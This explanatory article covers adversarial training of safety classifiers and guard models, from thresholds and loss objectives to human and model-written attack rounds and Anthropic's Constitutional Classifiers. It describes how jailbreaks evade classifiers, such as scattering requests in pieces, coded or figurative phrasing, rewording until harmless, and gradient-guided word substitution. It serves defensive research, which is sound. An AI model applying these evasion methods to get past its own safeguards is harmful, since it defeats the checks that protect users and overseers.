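# Training Safety Classifiers on Attacks, and How Much of the Vulnerability Space the Attacks Cover

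## What a safety classifier is and why it is trained on attacks

A safety classifier is a model that scores text as harmful or harmless so that an AI system can block the harmful text. Developers also call it a filter, a guardrail or a guard model. It works alongside a large language model and is usually much smaller. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the classifiers around the company's Fable 5 model are meant to detect when a user asks for help with a potentially harmful cybersecurity task or the model produces a potentially harmful answer. In either case, they stop the response. Anthropic notes that they sometimes miss dangerous content and that users sometimes prompt the model in unusual ways to trick them.

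Developers train safety classifiers on attacks because, once a classifier trained on ordinary examples is in use, some people will deliberately search for harmful text that it fails to flag. In adversarial training, people or programs attack the classifier before those users do, and developers retrain it on the labelled results. Whether the retrained classifier also stops attacks that nobody tried is a separate and much harder question.

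### Where the classifier sits

*SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails, sorts them by when they act: on the user's input before the language model receives it, on the model's internal activity while it computes, or on the finished output. Many systems combine stages. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one classifier on the input and another on the output of Anthropic's Claude models. The input classifier scores the whole prompt. The output classifier rescores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can stop an answer partway through.

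*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that can get past separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Some scatter a harmful request in innocent-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others make the model answer in coded or figurative language, which looks harmless to anyone who has not seen the question. The paper replaces the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that scores the answer together with the prompt. Participants in a bounty programme then looked for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that defeat the safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The rate per query was about half as high for the new classifier, but two vulnerabilities are few to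 base a rate on, and the two systems guarded different Claude models.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier's output is normally a number between 0 and 1. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) shows how to get one from a language model that begins its verdict with the word "safe" or "unsafe". The model assigns a raw score to each word, $z_u$ to "unsafe" and $z_s$ to "safe", and the gap between the two scores fixes the probability $p$ that the text is unsafe:

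$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,z_s - z_u}}$$

The system blocks the text when this probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, which the operator can set. Some guard models reverse the scale. For those tested in *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), 1 means safe and the default cut-off is 0.5.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier passes, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, ties a high false negative rate to unsafe content reaching users and a high false positive rate to a system that people find hard to use. Suppose a classifier receives 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless messages (the numbers are invented):

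| Threshold | Harmful messages passed | False negative rate | Harmless messages blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 40% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5% | 500 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 catches 35 more harmful messages and blocks 490 more harmless ones. Because harmless messages are much more common, they make up about five in six of the messages blocked at the lowest setting.

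Operators therefore tend to fix the false positive rate first, then catch as many attacks as they can at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues set the exchange classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Sharma and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed caps. An operator can also put detection first, as Anthropic did when it accepted many wrongly blocked biology questions because misuse in that field could be catastrophic (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Publicly available guard models vary a great deal in how they balance false positives against detection. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. The LlamaGuard models allowed 97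 to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5 to 21.8% of the harmful ones.

Moving a threshold only helps if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard that reasons in text before giving its verdict. 99.8% of the guard's scores were at zero or one, and with false positives limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harmful content. Error rates can also change when the threshold stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, after developers update that model. The paper counts a probe as damaged if its false positives at least double or fall to half or less.

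### The ordinary objective and the adversarial one

Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the score that a classifier with parameters $\theta$ gives to text $x$, and $y$ for the true label, 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if not. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong the score is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which grows without limit as the classifier becomes confident in the wrong answer. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small on examples from some distribution $D$:

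$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,]$$

An average can be excellent while rare inputs go badly wrong, and an attacker only needs the rare inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the objective. Carried over to text, with $S(x)$ as the set of all rewrites of $x$ that keep its meaning, it becomes:

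$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\,\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which takes an example and finds the rewrite on which the classifier does worst. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters so that even this worst rewrite gets roughly the right score. The trainer can reuse the label $y$ because the rewrites must keep the example's meaning.

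Mądry and colleagues worked with images, where $S(x)$ is the set of images that differ from the original by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$ in each pixel. Pixel values are continuous, so one can compute how the loss changes with each of them. The attack nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the permitted range, and repeats. This may not find the true maximum, but when they restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around an image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that the approximation is good. If the loss stays low at the maximum, no permitted change fools the network. This guarantee covers only images in $S(x)$, and even there, their network for small colour photographs kept only 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks. Eight years later, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still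 described this restricted problem as largely unsolved in *Position*.

For text, $S(x)$ is hard to define because two different sentences are never indistinguishable in the way that two images can be, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They asked people whether two attacks that swapped words for synonyms preserved meaning, as they were supposed to. On a five-point scale of agreement, the attacks scored 3.28 and 2.70, below the researchers' threshold of 4. When the researchers enforced meaning and grammar more strictly in one of the attacks, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of the apparent weakness depended on how strictly $S(x)$ was defined. Training a model on examples from the looser attack also lowered its accuracy, while training on examples from the stricter one did not, probably because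 some of the looser rewrites no longer matched their labels.

Someone attacking a safety classifier also doesn't have to start from a given text. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) ranks attackers by how much freedom they have, from those who must make an undetectable change to an assigned input to those who may submit anything. A person seeking dangerous instructions has nearly the most freedom, because they can use any input that still carries the harmful request. Rando and colleagues add that the input space is discrete and virtually infinite, which makes automatic search over it barely better than random guessing.

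In practice, then, developers drop the maximum and put samples in its place. They choose some attacker $A$, which may be a group of contractors, a language model or a program, collect the attacks it produces, and train on a mixture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim A}\,[\,L(\theta, x', y')\,]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attacks. Sharma and colleagues did something of this sort. They gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques, had it write new attacks, and trained on these together with other synthetic examples and a large pool of harmless text. The formula looks like a small change from the previous one but gives up the guarantee. A low worst-case loss covers every member of $S(x)$, while a low average over samples covers only the sort of thing that $A$ tends to produce.

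### The vulnerability space

The set of inputs that adversarial training is meant to empty can be written down exactly. With $y(x)$ for the true label of $x$, the vulnerability space of a classifier at threshold $\tau$ is

$$V(\theta, \tau) = \{\, x : y(x) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ f_\theta(x) < \tau \,\}$$

that is, everything that is truly harmful and scores too low to trigger a block. The definition assumes that a true label exists. For borderline requests people disagree about it, and Rando and colleagues observe that "harmful" has no formal definition at all.

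This set differs from the false negative rate. The rate weights each miss by how often that input appears in a test collection, so a huge region of $V$ that ordinary users never enter adds almost nothing to it. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence, searches for that region.

There are two ways to make $V$ smaller. Lowering $\tau$ requires no retraining and can only remove members from $V$, but it produces more false positives. Changing $\theta$ through training is less predictable. It should remove the sampled attacks and inputs that the classifier treats similarly, but it may leave distant regions as they were, and nothing in the objective prevents new members from appearing. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model defines a fixed distribution of inputs, and that a defender who trains on samples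 from it can do better against that procedure. Against other attacks, the benefit depends on how much they have in common with the ones used in training. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a filter for injuries in fiction, and in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* they wrote that such training would help if the attacks sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs.

Nobody can list $V$ to check that condition, and counting its members would be pointless because a single successful attack has endless paraphrases. Coverage instead means how many kinds of attack in $V$ a training set represents. Measuring it requires deciding when two attacks are of different kinds.

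### New wording, new technique, new topic

An attacker can reword a request for help making a restricted chemical, or keep the same goal but construct the attack differently, such as by scattering the request across computer code. The attacker can also ask about something else, such as breaking into a network. Each of these may be new to the classifier in a different sense, and catching one is little evidence that the classifier will catch the others.

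Wording alone can cause a safety classifier to make errors, even when no attacker chose the wording. Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses, kept the paraphrases that preserved the meaning, and scored them with six guard models. Of the responses a model had confidently rated unsafe, 36 to 75%, depending on the model, had at least one paraphrase that flipped the verdict. (Several of the figures are suspiciously round, so there may have been few such responses.) They then trained the models to give paraphrases the same score, and the average flip rate fell for all six. The improvement was less consistent on styles absent from training, such as legal jargon. On those styles, LLaMA Guard v3's flip rate dropped from 58 to 37% among texts it had confidently called unsafe, but rose from 6 to 10% among those it had confidently called safe.

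An attack technique is a way of constructing an attack, whatever its wording or goal. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, separate technique from goal by running 19 attacks on the same 100 harmful goals. The scattered requests that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers used a new technique to pursue the same forbidden subject matter.

A new harmful topic is different because someone has to decide that it is harmful before a classifier can be wrong about it. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) tested whether programs could find such topics unaided. They left out one type of toxic comment at a time, such as threats, and asked the programs for comments that fooled a toxicity classifier and belonged to the missing type. One method's comments fooled the classifier 35 to 48% of the time but were mostly of familiar types.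 The best method met both requirements only about 5% of the time, using the language models of 2024.

Studies often mix these kinds of novelty. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guard model in Young's comparison, had 91.0% accuracy on prompts from public collections but only 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. Young suspects the public prompts had leaked into its training data. That may well be right, but the new prompts also used professional framings, such as corporate or research settings, so unfamiliar techniques could explain the drop as much as memorised wording.

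### Classifiers and models trained to resist attacks

Developers also train the chat or agent model itself to refuse harmful requests, and some of the evidence on adversarial training comes from that work. Luo and Han treat this training as a separate stage of defence from input and output guards. In both cases, developers train on samples from an attacker because they cannot find the worst possible attack. But a classifier fails when it scores a harmful text below the threshold, while a chat model fails when it gives a harmful answer, and someone then has to judge how harmful that answer is.

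The two defences can also differ greatly in strength. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their bounty programme. Of these, 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to be harmless. Adding an input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The starting rates were low partly because the participants had been attacking a guarded system and had often softened their questions to get through. On a separate set of attacks about chemical weapons, the success rate fell from 86% with harmlessness training alone to under 5% with classifiers.

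An attacker who gets a disguised request past a classifier also needs the model to understand it and answer it well. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two such disguises reduced accuracy on a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with one disguise, and 49% with the other. Some members of the vulnerability space are therefore much less useful to an attacker than others.

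Comparisons across the two literatures also need care because the attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of goals on which at least one attempt works. The second figure rises with the number of attempts. Luo and Han sent undisguised harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open chat model, and succeeded on 58% of the goals within five attempts and 98% within eighty. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same increase in attempts raised the rate from 5% to 9%.

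## Training on attacks written by people

Early projects that trained classifiers on sampled attacks had people write the attacks. These attackers write harmful text and try to get it past the current classifier, and other people check that the text really is harmful. The developers then add the checked examples to the training set, retrain the classifier and have the attackers try again. Old tricks should stop working after each round, so the attackers have to look for new ones, and the training set should gradually cover more kinds of attack. In practice, coverage depends a great deal on how the attackers search and what earns them a reward.

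### Build it, break it, fix it

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, used the loop to train a classifier of offensive messages. They adapted the idea from a secure programming contest. They first trained the language model BERT on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a tenth of them offensive. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that the classifier would label inoffensive but that they themselves would find unacceptable in a "friendly conversation with someone you just met online". They could earn up to five points, with two attempts at each point, and saw the classifier's label after every attempt. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

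Each round produced 1,000 offensive messages, which the researchers mixed with nine times as many harmless ones from ordinary chats. They retrained the classifier on the data from every round so far, together with the Wikipedia comments. Over three rounds, the attackers' average score fell from 4.56 points to 2.56 and then 1.6. A comparison group, who wrote offensive messages without trying to get past a classifier, used profanity in 18.2% of them. The attackers used it in 2.6% of their messages in the first round and 1.2% in the third. They relied more on negation, figurative language and remarks that offend only a reader with the right background knowledge.

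The comparison group wrote as many messages as the attackers, so Dinan and colleagues could train a classifier on each set. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags). A perfect score is 100.

| Training data | Wikipedia test | Ordinary offensive messages | Attacks from all three rounds |
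|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 (every attack had to beat this classifier) |
| With ordinary messages added | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| With attacks added | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

Training on attacks helped a great deal against further attacks from the same rounds, but on other tests it did worse than training on ordinary data. On the Wikipedia test, recall rose from 82% with the original classifier to 86% with the retrained one, while precision fell from 85% to 71%, because the retrained classifier flagged more harmless text as well as more harmful text. An operator may be able to get part of the same robustness by lowering the original classifier's threshold.

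The researchers then changed the task so that workers saw part of a conversation and had to continue it with something offensive. A reply that is harmless by itself can be cruel as an answer to what came before. Although the classifier had been retrained on all three rounds of attacks, the workers' average score went back up to 2.89. About 77% of the messages they tried got past both classifiers, compared with 18% in the previous round. Training on three rounds of single-message attacks had not protected the classifier against this technique, which is unsurprising because the classifier was built to judge one message at a time.

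### The Redwood injury classifier

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wanted to find out whether the loop could bring a classifier close to never failing. Their classifier checked for injuries in fan fiction written by a language model. The model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. If the classifier judged that the new sentence introduced an injury or made an earlier one worse, the system discarded it and drew another. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Labellers without special training could recognise injuries fairly easily, but no program could determine the correct label, so people had to label everything.

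The first classifier learned from 166,210 snippets of story. Three rounds of attack followed, each using a different method:

| Source of examples | Number for training | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Round 1: written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Round 2: paraphrased by a language model | 12,514 | 21% |
| Round 3: rewritten with a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

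In the first round, contractors typed a story and its next sentence into a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit the text once its score fell below 0.05, provided they believed it contained an injury. Other labellers agreed in fewer than half of the cases and found the rest harmless or unclear, so the contractors' own judgments were unreliable labels.

In the second round, the language model GPT-3 rewrote the contractors' attacks with new names and details. The team discarded rewrites that the classifier caught, and people labelled the rest. Ziegler explained in an interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), that checking a text takes much less time than inventing one.

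For the third round, contractors received a passage with an injury in it and edited it until the classifier passed it. The team gave them a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. If $f$ is the classifier's output and $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents word $i$ inside the model, the highlighting followed

$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

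which is large when a small change to the word's representation would change the output a lot. Clicking on a word opened a menu of plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractor chose among them and made sure that the injury was still there.

The team trained four classifiers, the first on the original stories and the other three with another round of attacks added each time. Each attack replaced an ordinary snippet, so all four classifiers had 166,210 training examples, and any improvement had to come from what the attacks contained. Attacks made up about 11% of the last classifier's training set.

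To choose thresholds, Ziegler and colleagues had people compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. They took the lowest threshold at which they could still be confident that people would prefer the filtered sentence at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no loss of quality. This threshold was around 0.002, so the classifiers blocked any sentence they gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. They also blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets. That rate would be too high for most chatbots, but a story can continue in many ways, so the system could draw another sentence. Ziegler agreed with Filan that filtering would probably reduce quality more on a task that allowed less freedom. On ordinary stories, each of the four classifiers missed only 2 or 3 of 2,447 injuries, too few to tell them apart, so any benefit from adversarial training could be seen only under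 attack.

Adversarial training made the classifier moderately harder to attack, roughly doubling the time contractors needed to find an attack. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes on the original classifier to 44 minutes on the final one (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). With the tool, it rose from 13 minutes to 26, so the tool offset much of the increase from training. The extra time might deter a casual attacker, but a person could still find several attacks on the final classifier in an afternoon.

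The team also tried the attacks made against each classifier on the other three. The tool accepts only attacks that succeed against their target, so only the results on the other classifiers are informative. The final classifier caught most of the attacks aimed at earlier ones, while attacks aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Retraining had therefore removed vulnerabilities and added few new ones, at least in the part of the vulnerability space that the contractors searched.

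The contractors' attacks covered a fairly small part of the vulnerability space. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied some of the contractors, picked people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and a lot of patience. Their first ideas, such as euphemisms and double negatives, failed. They then found strategies that worked, including figurative description and implying an event without stating it, and concentrated on variations of those. This produces attacks efficiently but is a poor way to find new strategies. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors had used only a handful of strategies and that there were almost certainly more.

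The contractors' attacks became milder as training progressed, partly because of who was searching. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier they had beaten, and the average severity declined. But more severe failures remained. A researcher who used the same tool with different search habits took about an hour to produce a passage in which a character unambiguously dies, whereas most of the contractors' attacks had only hinted at an injury.

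### Redwood's later assessment

Soon afterwards, Ziegler wrote under his username, dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that Redwood's first announcement had been too positive, and Redwood added a notice to it. The project had aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and the result fell well short. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random stories or eliminated blatant failures. After the paper came out, a colleague found another blatant failure in about 40 minutes, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

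A follow-up test raised doubts about how much the classifier had learned from the attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, it passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set, although labellers had marked most of them as injurious. The gains at a threshold of 0.002 must therefore have come from shifts among low scores. dmz suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier detecting signs that text was made with the attack tool and scoring that text slightly higher. A classifier can do that without getting better at recognising injuries, and it would help little against an attacker who worked differently.

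The retrospective does not call this a negative result for adversarial training, because poor choices in the project could explain it. The model was small, and a few thousand attacks may have been too few for it to learn from. The instructions rewarded contractors for low scores rather than severity. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so a contractor with a simple tactic could keep using it. Ziegler thought that many small batches, with retraining after each, would have made such tactics useless sooner and forced the contractors into other parts of the space.

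### Twenty rounds compared with one

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested frequent retraining on a different task, natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a given sentence follows from it. The study used only ten passages so that a modest amount of data could improve the model quickly, simulating a much longer effort on a wider task. Crowdworkers wrote sentences about these passages in 20 rounds of 550. One group wrote without a model, a second tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

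To check each sentence, at least three other workers labelled it without seeing the writer's label. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and the sentence stayed only if four of the five gave the same answer. Between 6,911 and 7,684 of the 11,000 sentences in each group passed this check.

For the test, the three authors who took part and five other researchers wrote 1,000 sentences about the same passages without trying to fool a model. After the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate, but then it levelled off and the others overtook it. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against the updated model was 84.4% accurate. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. The model trained on attacks against the fixed model scored in between. Even with about 700 training examples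 per passage, the best model was still well below the 93.2% that people scored.

Workers also wrote more varied sentences when the model was updated. Wallace and colleagues compared each sentence with its nearest neighbour in the same set, using a measure of shared wording on which a higher number means more repetition. The average was 41.2 with no model, 41.9 with the fixed model and 39.5 with the updated one. The differences are small, but they suggest that having a model to fool did not increase variety unless the model changed. Workers could fool the fixed model at about the same rate in round 20 as in round 1, and by this measure their sentences were slightly more alike than those of workers with no model.

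*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reported a less encouraging result a year before Redwood's retrospective. The researchers randomly assigned 741 workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either to fool one of two models or with no model present. Workers trying to fool a model received a bonus for each question it got wrong and could double their pay that way. The workers wrote questions in a single round, and the models did not change. The researchers then trained several models on equal numbers of questions from each source.

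On test sets that other researchers had built by fooling models, training on adversarial questions usually worked better than training on ordinary ones. RoBERTa gained roughly 6 to 10 percentage points. On 12 other question-answering collections, training on adversarial questions usually gave worse results. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on 9 of the 12, and by more than 10 points on 6 of those. DROP, one collection where adversarial questions often worked better, was itself built through an adversarial process.

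Kaushik and colleagues saw part of the reason in the questions. The BERT model seems to have been good at dates, and workers who noticed would have stopped asking about them. The ordinary validation data had 148 questions beginning with "when", but the validation data made up of questions that fooled BERT had only 50. Training on questions selected this way teaches a model about its weak points but gives it little practice at the rest of the task. Adding the original training data narrowed the gap.

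The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one round, and ordinary data also did better in the early rounds of the experiment by Wallace and colleagues. Their model had already learned from three large collections of ordinary examples, which probably protected it from the narrowing that hurt the question-answering models. The experts' test also covered the same ten passages as the training data. On two outside test sets, the final models from all three collection methods had about the same accuracy, and none improved on the starting model. Twenty rounds of attacks therefore improved coverage of the passages the attackers worked on, with no measurable benefit beyond them.

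Dinan et al. and the Redwood team each stopped after three rounds of attacks on single texts. A round meant something different in each project, so it is unclear whether 20 rounds would have been enough for either. But the comparison gives some reason to think that results from only a few rounds understate how well the method can work, and that more rounds would not have stopped kinds of attack that no contractor was trying.

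### Why attackers drift towards borderline cases

As a classifier improves, people who attack it tend to write text whose label is debatable. They are told to lower the classifier's score while keeping the text harmful, but the easiest way to lower the score is often to make the text a little less harmful. For example, an attacker may replace a description of a wound with a hint that someone may have been hurt. Attackers stop while they can still defend the claim that the text describes an injury, and they have to go closer to that limit to get past a stronger classifier.

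Mistaken labels would accumulate even if the attackers never changed their behaviour. Suppose that a share $m$ of what they submit is actually harmless, that the classifier blocks a share $a$ of harmless submissions, and that it passes a share $b$ of harmful ones. The share of harmless texts among the apparently successful attacks is then

$$\frac{m(1-a)}{m(1-a) + (1-m)\,b}$$

If $m$ is 5% and $a$ is 1% (invented figures), and the classifier misses 40% of harmful texts, about 12% of its apparent failures are harmless texts that it was right to pass. That share rises to 51% when the classifier misses 5% of harmful texts, and to 84% when it misses 1%. At those two lower miss rates, a developer who accepted the attackers' labels would be training the classifier mostly on correct decisions marked as errors. This may partly explain why Kaushik and colleagues got better results from a random sample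 of the questions that workers wrote while trying to fool a model than from only the questions that succeeded. They had other workers check about a fifth of the questions, so some errors must have remained.

Checking every label helps, but checkers also disagree more often about attacks than about ordinary text. In Redwood's test data, two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of attacks. A third person decided the disputed labels, but the snippets themselves were still ambiguous. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, labellers of the test data also had no "Unsure" option, and they marked many borderline attacks as injuries. Some of the successes behind the 26-minute figure were therefore barely injuries, and the final classifier may have been harder to beat with a serious attack than the figure suggests. But a researcher still found an unambiguous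 death that the classifier missed in about an hour.

Disputed examples also pose a problem for training. Wallace and colleagues discarded them, which removed about 37% of the sentences written against the updated model (including some that were malformed) and 30% of those written without a model. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the set has few examples near the boundary, where attackers concentrate. Redwood instead counted "Unsure" as injurious during training, which makes the classifier more cautious and probably raises false positives. *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* (Li and Michael, 2022) found that training on adversarial data left a model's confidence less well matched to how often it was right, especially on ambiguous inputs, and that mixing in naturally occurring data reduced the effect. In a safety classifier, such overconfidence would make the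 threshold a less reliable control over borderline text.

Changing what counts as a successful attack can avoid some of this trouble. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest for testing machine learning systems in which attackers may submit any input whose correct label is unambiguous. Ziegler came to a similar view after the injury project. He told Filan that he wished the team had used a narrow definition of the failure it cared about and a broader one for training. The classifier would then learn to block doubtful cases as a safety margin, but only missing a clear injury would count as a failure in the test.

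## Training on attacks written by language models

A language model can do most of the work of writing and labelling attacks if developers decide on the labels first. They write down what the classifier should block and then have the model write examples of it, so every example comes with a label. They can also generate a new training set whenever the rules change. The main example here is Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues trained largely on text written by language models.

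### From written rules to labelled examples

A constitution here is a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the rules on harmful content cover acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, as well as evading the controls on them. A second list describes what the classifier should allow, including ordinary chemistry and everyday requests unrelated to chemistry. It also covers harmful requests on other subjects, such as setting up a phishing scam, because this classifier is only for chemical weapons.

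Sharma and colleagues used these rules to prompt a helpful-only model, a language model trained to be useful but not to refuse. It wrote questions across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out refusals, because even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and labelling those refusals as harmful would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful.

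The researchers then transformed the examples in ways meant to preserve their meaning, so that the labels still applied. They translated and paraphrased the examples, varied the system prompt, rewrote them in the form of known jailbreaks, and combined several of these changes. The resulting examples resemble members of $S(x)$, the set of meaning-preserving rewrites in the adversarial objective, but the researchers did not search that set for the rewrite on which the classifier did worst. Much of the training data therefore resembles attacks but had not fooled any model.

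Automated red teaming comes closer to adversarial training. The researchers gave a helpful-only model a forbidden question and descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques. The model outlined a conversation in stages and then filled in each stage, which let it produce long attacks over several turns. A program tried these attacks on a target system, and other models judged whether the target refused and whether its answer was harmful. Successful attacks went into a pool that supplied examples for later attempts.

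At first, these attacks made the classifiers worse. Many had only made the target produce something that looked harmful but didn't answer the original question, and classifiers trained on them blocked too many harmless prompts. The researchers therefore compared the target's answer to each attack with a helpful-only model's answer to the undisguised question, and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough. Redwood's contractors had a similar problem when their attacks drifted towards barely injurious texts. To balance the remaining attacks, the researchers added about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. They didn't always use this data, and when they did, the attacks and harmless questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training examples.

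The last ingredient was a large pool of harmless text, which came from contractors and not from users' conversations.

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

The input classifier reads the whole prompt inside a template that asks whether it is harmful, and predicts the next word of the verdict. The output classifier has to judge an answer while the user is already reading it. Sharma and colleagues gave it a small extra layer that produces a raw score $z_k$ after each token $k$. For an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and label $y$, the loss is

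$$\beta\, L_{\text{next}}(t_1,\dots,t_T) + \sum_{k=1}^{T} L(y, p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability, after $k$ tokens, that the complete answer is harmful, and $L$ is the cross-entropy between that prediction and the label. The first term is the usual loss for predicting the next token. It acts as a regulariser, which discourages the model from fitting the new task too narrowly, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

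At every token, the classifier is trained to predict the label of the complete answer, even though the opening words of a harmful answer may be innocent. It therefore learns to predict from a fragment whether the complete answer will be harmful. If it learned only from finished answers, its scores on fragments would be less reliable, and the system uses those scores to decide when to stop an answer.

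The probability itself changes during training:

$$p_k = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_k) + \omega \max_{j \le k} \sigma(z_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ converts a raw score into a number between 0 and 1. In use, a single score above the threshold permanently stops the answer, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far. Training on that maximum alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects the update. The weight $\omega$ therefore starts at 0, where each token counts separately, and rises to 1 by three quarters of the way through training.

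The researchers chose token scores for the output classifier because they made it simpler to stop an answer partway, although a classifier that predicted a verdict as its next word, as the input classifier does, was somewhat more accurate. To check whether the system stopped answers early enough, they cut off 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts at the point where the output classifier would have stopped them. A language model judged that 117 (1.17%) of the shortened answers already contained harmful information.

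### The bounty programme and the automated test

The two main evaluations tested different systems, and neither result applies directly to the other system.

| | Bounty programme | Automated test |
|---|---|---|
| System | Early prototype | Later version |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | People who could adapt | A fixed set of generated attempts |
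| Trained on automated red teaming | Yes | No |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Main result | No report answered all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model | Over 95% of attempts refused, against 14% without classifiers |

For the bounty programme, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for each report. The researchers counted 183 active participants. From usage logs, calibrated against participants' own reports, they estimated about 4,720 hours of work, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The often quoted figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of that range.

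A language model graded each answer by how much it shared with answers from a helpful-only model. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions in at least half as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, but none covered all ten. At about the same level of detail as the helpful-only model, no report covered more than five questions, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. One report's apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

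The questions also varied widely in difficulty. More than 30 reports got at least half the detail on the easiest question, but only four did on the hardest, so different questions could have produced a quite different result. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly reworded questions until they sounded harmless, or drew out long answers that happened to contain many of the graded terms. They concluded that participants had exploited the grading more than the classifiers. That may be true, but Anthropic paid for answers that passed the grading, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger.

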